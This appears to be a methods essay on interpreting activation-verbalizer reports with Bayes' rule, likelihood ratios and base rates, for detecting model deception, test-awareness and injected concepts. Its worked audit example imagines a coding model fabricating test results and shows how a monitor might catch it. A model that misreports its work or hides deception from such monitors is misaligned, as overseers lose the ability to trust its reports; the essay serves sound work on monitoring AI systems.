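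Lilienfeld and colleagues add that researchers validating a sign start with people whose condition they know and count how many show the sign, while a clinician starts with someone who shows the sign and has to infer the condition. Tests of verbalizers are often designed like the validation studies. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, tested theirs on equal numbers of answers that a hint had and hadn't influenced. Their results can't show how often a report of influence would be right in ordinary use, where hints may affect far fewer answers.

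### From a report to a probability

The calculation uses four quantities:

- sensitivity, which is how often the verbalizer reports the state when it is present;
- the false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports the state when it is absent;
- prevalence, which is how common the state is in the cases under study;
- predictive value, which is the probability that the state is present, given a report of it.

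Bayes' rule connects them and is simplest when written in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 50 per cent is odds of 1 and 2 per cent is odds of 2/98.

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / false-alarm rate

The verbalizer above has assumed rates of 80 and 4 per cent, so its likelihood ratio is 20. The table applies these rates to 1,000 transcripts.

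| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with the state | 500 | 20 |
| Correct reports | 400 | 16 |
| False alarms | 20 | 39 |
| Predictive value | 95% | 29% |

At a prevalence of 2 per cent, the verbalizer fails Meehl and Rosen's test. Someone who believed every answer it gave would be right about 957 of the 1,000 transcripts, while someone who always answered "no deception" would be right about 980. With a likelihood ratio of 20, a report raises the probability of the state above one half only if the prevalence is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

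The same rule applies when the verbalizer doesn't report the state. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate), which here is 0.2/0.96, or about 0.21. This lowers a belief of 50 per cent to 17 per cent. If the sensitivity were 20 per cent, the lack of a report would lower it only to 45 per cent.

A researcher can base her starting belief on the transcript as well as the prevalence. But if she has already raised it because the transcript looks suspicious, she needs a likelihood ratio measured on transcripts that look equally suspicious. Otherwise she may count the same words as evidence twice, once when she reads them and again when the verbalizer recovers them from the activation.

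### Two meanings of "base rate"

People use "base rate" both for how often a verbalizer reports a state and for how often the state occurs. The two can differ greatly:

share reported = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

In the example with a prevalence of 2 per cent, the verbalizer reports deception in 5.5 per cent of transcripts. A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards:

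prevalence = (share reported − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The sensitivity of the test-awareness measure that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used is unknown, because nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested. If, for example, the measure flags 20 per cent of transcripts and has a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, a sensitivity of 80 per cent would mean that the model is aware in about 21 per cent of transcripts, while a sensitivity of 30 per cent would mean that it is aware in about 62 per cent.

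Published confabulation rates can't be used as the false-alarm rate in the formula. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. A judge found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims they generated. These percentages are shares of the claims the verbalizer made, so they resemble a predictive value.

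Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting such a figure with any description and treating it as the lowest reasonable estimate of how often the verbalizer confabulates about the model's processing, where claims are harder to check. This is a sensible default when nothing else is known, but an average over all claims may overstate the error rate for broad themes and understate it for details.

A false description can still be good evidence, because the likelihood ratio depends on how much more often the description occurs when the state is present than when it is absent, not on whether its wording is true. When Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the descriptions, it picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. One source text identified Jonn Hart as a stage name and gave the singer's real name. Its description included several wrong names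 but correctly identified the topic as someone's "actual full name".

### A report that barely matters

The puzzle oracle in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reported missing information for 78 per cent of the incomplete puzzles and 59 per cent of the complete ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 78/59, or 1.3. If a researcher thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a puzzle was incomplete, the report should raise her belief to about 13 per cent:

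(10/90) × 1.32 = 0.147, and 0.147 / 1.147 = 12.8%

Even this may be too high. With 54 text segments in each condition, the ratio could plausibly lie between 1.0 and 1.7, which would put her belief between 10 and 16 per cent. When the words at the tested position were identical, the ratio was 57/59, just under 1, so the report should leave her belief where it was.

### What a clean set of controls can support

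A cautious researcher divides by the highest false-alarm rate consistent with her clean controls at 95 per cent confidence, because dividing by a rate of zero would make any report conclusive. The table applies this method to Lederman and Mahowald's 30 clean runs with Qwen and 50 with Llama.

| Model | Noticed an injection at its best layer | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio she can defend |
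|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.9% | 9.5% | 5.7 |
| Llama | 31.7% | 5.8% | 5.5 |

Even if a model noticed every injection, 30 control trials without a false positive couldn't support a likelihood ratio above about 10.5, or 50 such trials a ratio above 17. For a state with a prevalence of 1 per cent, a ratio of 10.5 gives a predictive value of less than 10 per cent. Defending a ratio of 100 would require 299 control trials without a false positive, as well as perfect sensitivity.

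These limits are deliberately pessimistic. To get a best guess, she could assume that every false-alarm rate was equally likely before the experiment. After n clean runs, the chance of a false alarm on the next run is then 1/(n + 2). For Qwen this is 1/32, or 3.1 per cent, and the ratio becomes 17. She could reasonably use 17 to choose what to investigate, but 5.7 is safer for a claim that others will rely on.

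Both ratios also come from a single prompt, which told the models that half of the trials would contain an injection. A prompt that described injections as rare might lead a model to answer "yes" less often, both with and without an injection.

### Common and uncommon answers

The strength of a report also depends on which word the model gives. Suppose that a model names the injected concept in a share c of the replies that name anything, and otherwise guesses. If a share g of its guesses are a particular word, the likelihood ratio for that word is

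(c + (1 − c)g) / ((1 − c)g) = 1 + c / ((1 − c)g)

Lederman and Mahowald's counts give g for "apple" and "dog", two of Qwen's common guesses. Neither word was among the 821 concepts they injected, so the wrong answers show what Qwen says when it guesses. The table assumes that c is 20 per cent and that a researcher initially assigns a 10 per cent probability to the reported word being the one injected.

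| Word | Share of wrong names | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 74.8% (3,542 of 4,733) | 1.3 | 13% |
| "dog" | 6.0% | 5.2 | 36% |
| A word Qwen gave wrongly 5 times (invented count) | 0.1% | 240 | 96% |

A report of "apple" is therefore about as uninformative as the oracle's report of missing information, while a word that Qwen hardly ever guesses can settle the question. The value for a rare word is less certain because it depends on a handful of guesses. It also applies only where the word is rare in context, since a model may well guess "dust" if the prompt mentions dust.

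A high ratio supports only the claim that someone injected the concept, not that the model noticed it.

### Why repeated readings don't multiply

If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two independent reports with a ratio of 20 each would have a combined ratio of 400 and raise a belief from 2 per cent to 89 per cent. Two readings of one activation are rarely independent, because whatever caused an error in the verbalizer's first reading can cause the same error in the second.

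Suppose the false-alarm rate of 4 per cent has two parts. In a share r of the transcripts without the state, here 3 per cent, the topic makes the verbalizer report the state at every reading. In the rest, each reading has a 1 per cent chance of a random false alarm. The probability that k readings are all false alarms is

r + (1 − r) × 0.01^k

The combined false-positive rate never falls below 3 per cent, so the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.03, or about 33, however many readings the researcher takes. At a prevalence of 2 per cent, her posterior probability can't exceed about 40 per cent.

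The shared part can be much larger than this. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, nearly all the claims from the autoencoder that started from false descriptions were implausible, so a second sample from it would be almost no check on the first.

The correct procedure is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of the second report among cases where the first report was already positive. A researcher can measure this on cases with known answers by counting how often repeated readings agree on a wrong answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing medical reasoning in health records, does this for repeated runs of the same system by separating cases where all runs agree on the right verdict from those where all agree on a wrong one.

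It is often easier to treat the whole procedure as one sign and measure its overall error rates. In their test for invented answers, Bazzani and Mossing drew 48 descriptions of each activation. Those 48 descriptions give a precise estimate of how often the verbalizer mentions an invention at that activation, but they count as one observation for a claim about that transcript. In their tests of what an activation reveals about a text's author, they told the judge to count repetitions of the same meaning as a single claim.

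Scores on the test for invented answers also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A researcher who trains her own verbalizer therefore can't assume it has the same error rates as another, even one trained the same way.

### When a weak report is worth having

A report with a predictive value of 29 per cent is a poor basis for an accusation, but it may be very useful for deciding what to check. In the example with 1,000 transcripts and 20 cases of deception, a researcher with time to check 55 transcripts would find about one case if she chose them at random and 16 if she checked the 55 that the verbalizer reported. The puzzle oracle would help much less. If 100 of 1,000 puzzles were incomplete, she would find between five and six by checking 55 at random and seven by checking 55 that the oracle reported.

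Whether to check the reports depends on the time involved. The figures in the table are for a check that takes one hour and always gives the right answer, and they exclude the time needed to run the verbalizer. The last three columns show the total hours.

| Policy | Checks | Missed cases | A miss costs 2 hours | A miss costs 100 hours | A miss costs 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 20 | 40 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
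| Check the reports | 55 | 4 | 63 | 455 | 2,055 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Checking only the reports leads to the smallest total loss when a miss is between about 3.4 and 236 times as bad as having to do a check. Below that range, the false alarms waste more time than the discoveries save, and above it, the four missed cases do too much harm. A verbalizer with low sensitivity is therefore least suitable for the most serious risks, unless the researcher can't check everything.

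Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using descriptions to generate hypotheses for more resource-intensive methods to test. Šekrst and Geld add that the standard of proof should rise with the harm that acting on a wrong explanation could do. They propose separating what a description identifies from how it characterizes the model's processing, and marking each characterization as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. This would help because autoencoders write guesses and accurate readings in the same fluent style.

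### An audit finding from start to finish

Suppose an auditor is reviewing transcripts in which a coding model reported that its software passed a set of tests. In one transcript, a verbalizer's description of the activation at the word "passed" mentions "fabricated test results". She wants to know whether the model made up the result. All the numbers in this example are invented.

She decided in advance to take descriptions at five positions and flag a transcript if at least three mentioned an invented result. This rule flagged 36 of 60 transcripts in which she knew the model had invented a result, a sensitivity of 60 per cent. It flagged none of 150 in which the tests had really run, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 2 per cent. She can therefore defend a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.02, or 30.

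For the prevalence, she uses an earlier check of 200 ordinary transcripts, which found two inventions, or 1 per cent. The flag raises this to 23 per cent:

(1/99) × 30 = 0.303, and 0.303 / 1.303 = 23%

But the software in this transcript uses mock data, which programmers make up for testing. A verbalizer could easily describe that as fabrication. She runs her rule on 100 honest transcripts about mock data, and it flags 15. If the rule is as sensitive on such transcripts as on others, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.15, or 4. If inventions are also as common there, her belief should be 3.9 per cent. Two cases in 200 are compatible with a prevalence of about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, so her belief could lie between 0.5 and 13 per cent.

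She then takes 20 more descriptions at the same positions, and most of them mention fabrication too. She repeats this on the known cases that the rule had flagged, and most of the new descriptions mention fabrication for 34 of the 36 inventions and 13 of the 15 honest transcripts. The additional likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.87, or about 1.1, so her belief rises only to 4.2 per cent. If she had multiplied her odds by 4 for each new description that mentioned fabrication, she would have become practically certain.

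The test server keeps a log, which takes half an hour to search. An uncaught invention leads to an average of 40 hours of repairs, so a search is worthwhile whenever the probability of an invention is above 0.5/40, or 1.25 per cent. She should therefore search the log at 4.2 per cent, though she would not have done so at 1 per cent.

Suppose the log lacks a record of the tests in 99 per cent of inventions and, because of occasional faults, in 0.2 per cent of honest cases. A missing record then has a likelihood ratio of 495 and would raise her belief from 4.2 to 96 per cent. Without the description, a missing record would have raised it from 1 to 83 per cent, but she would have had no reason to check the log.
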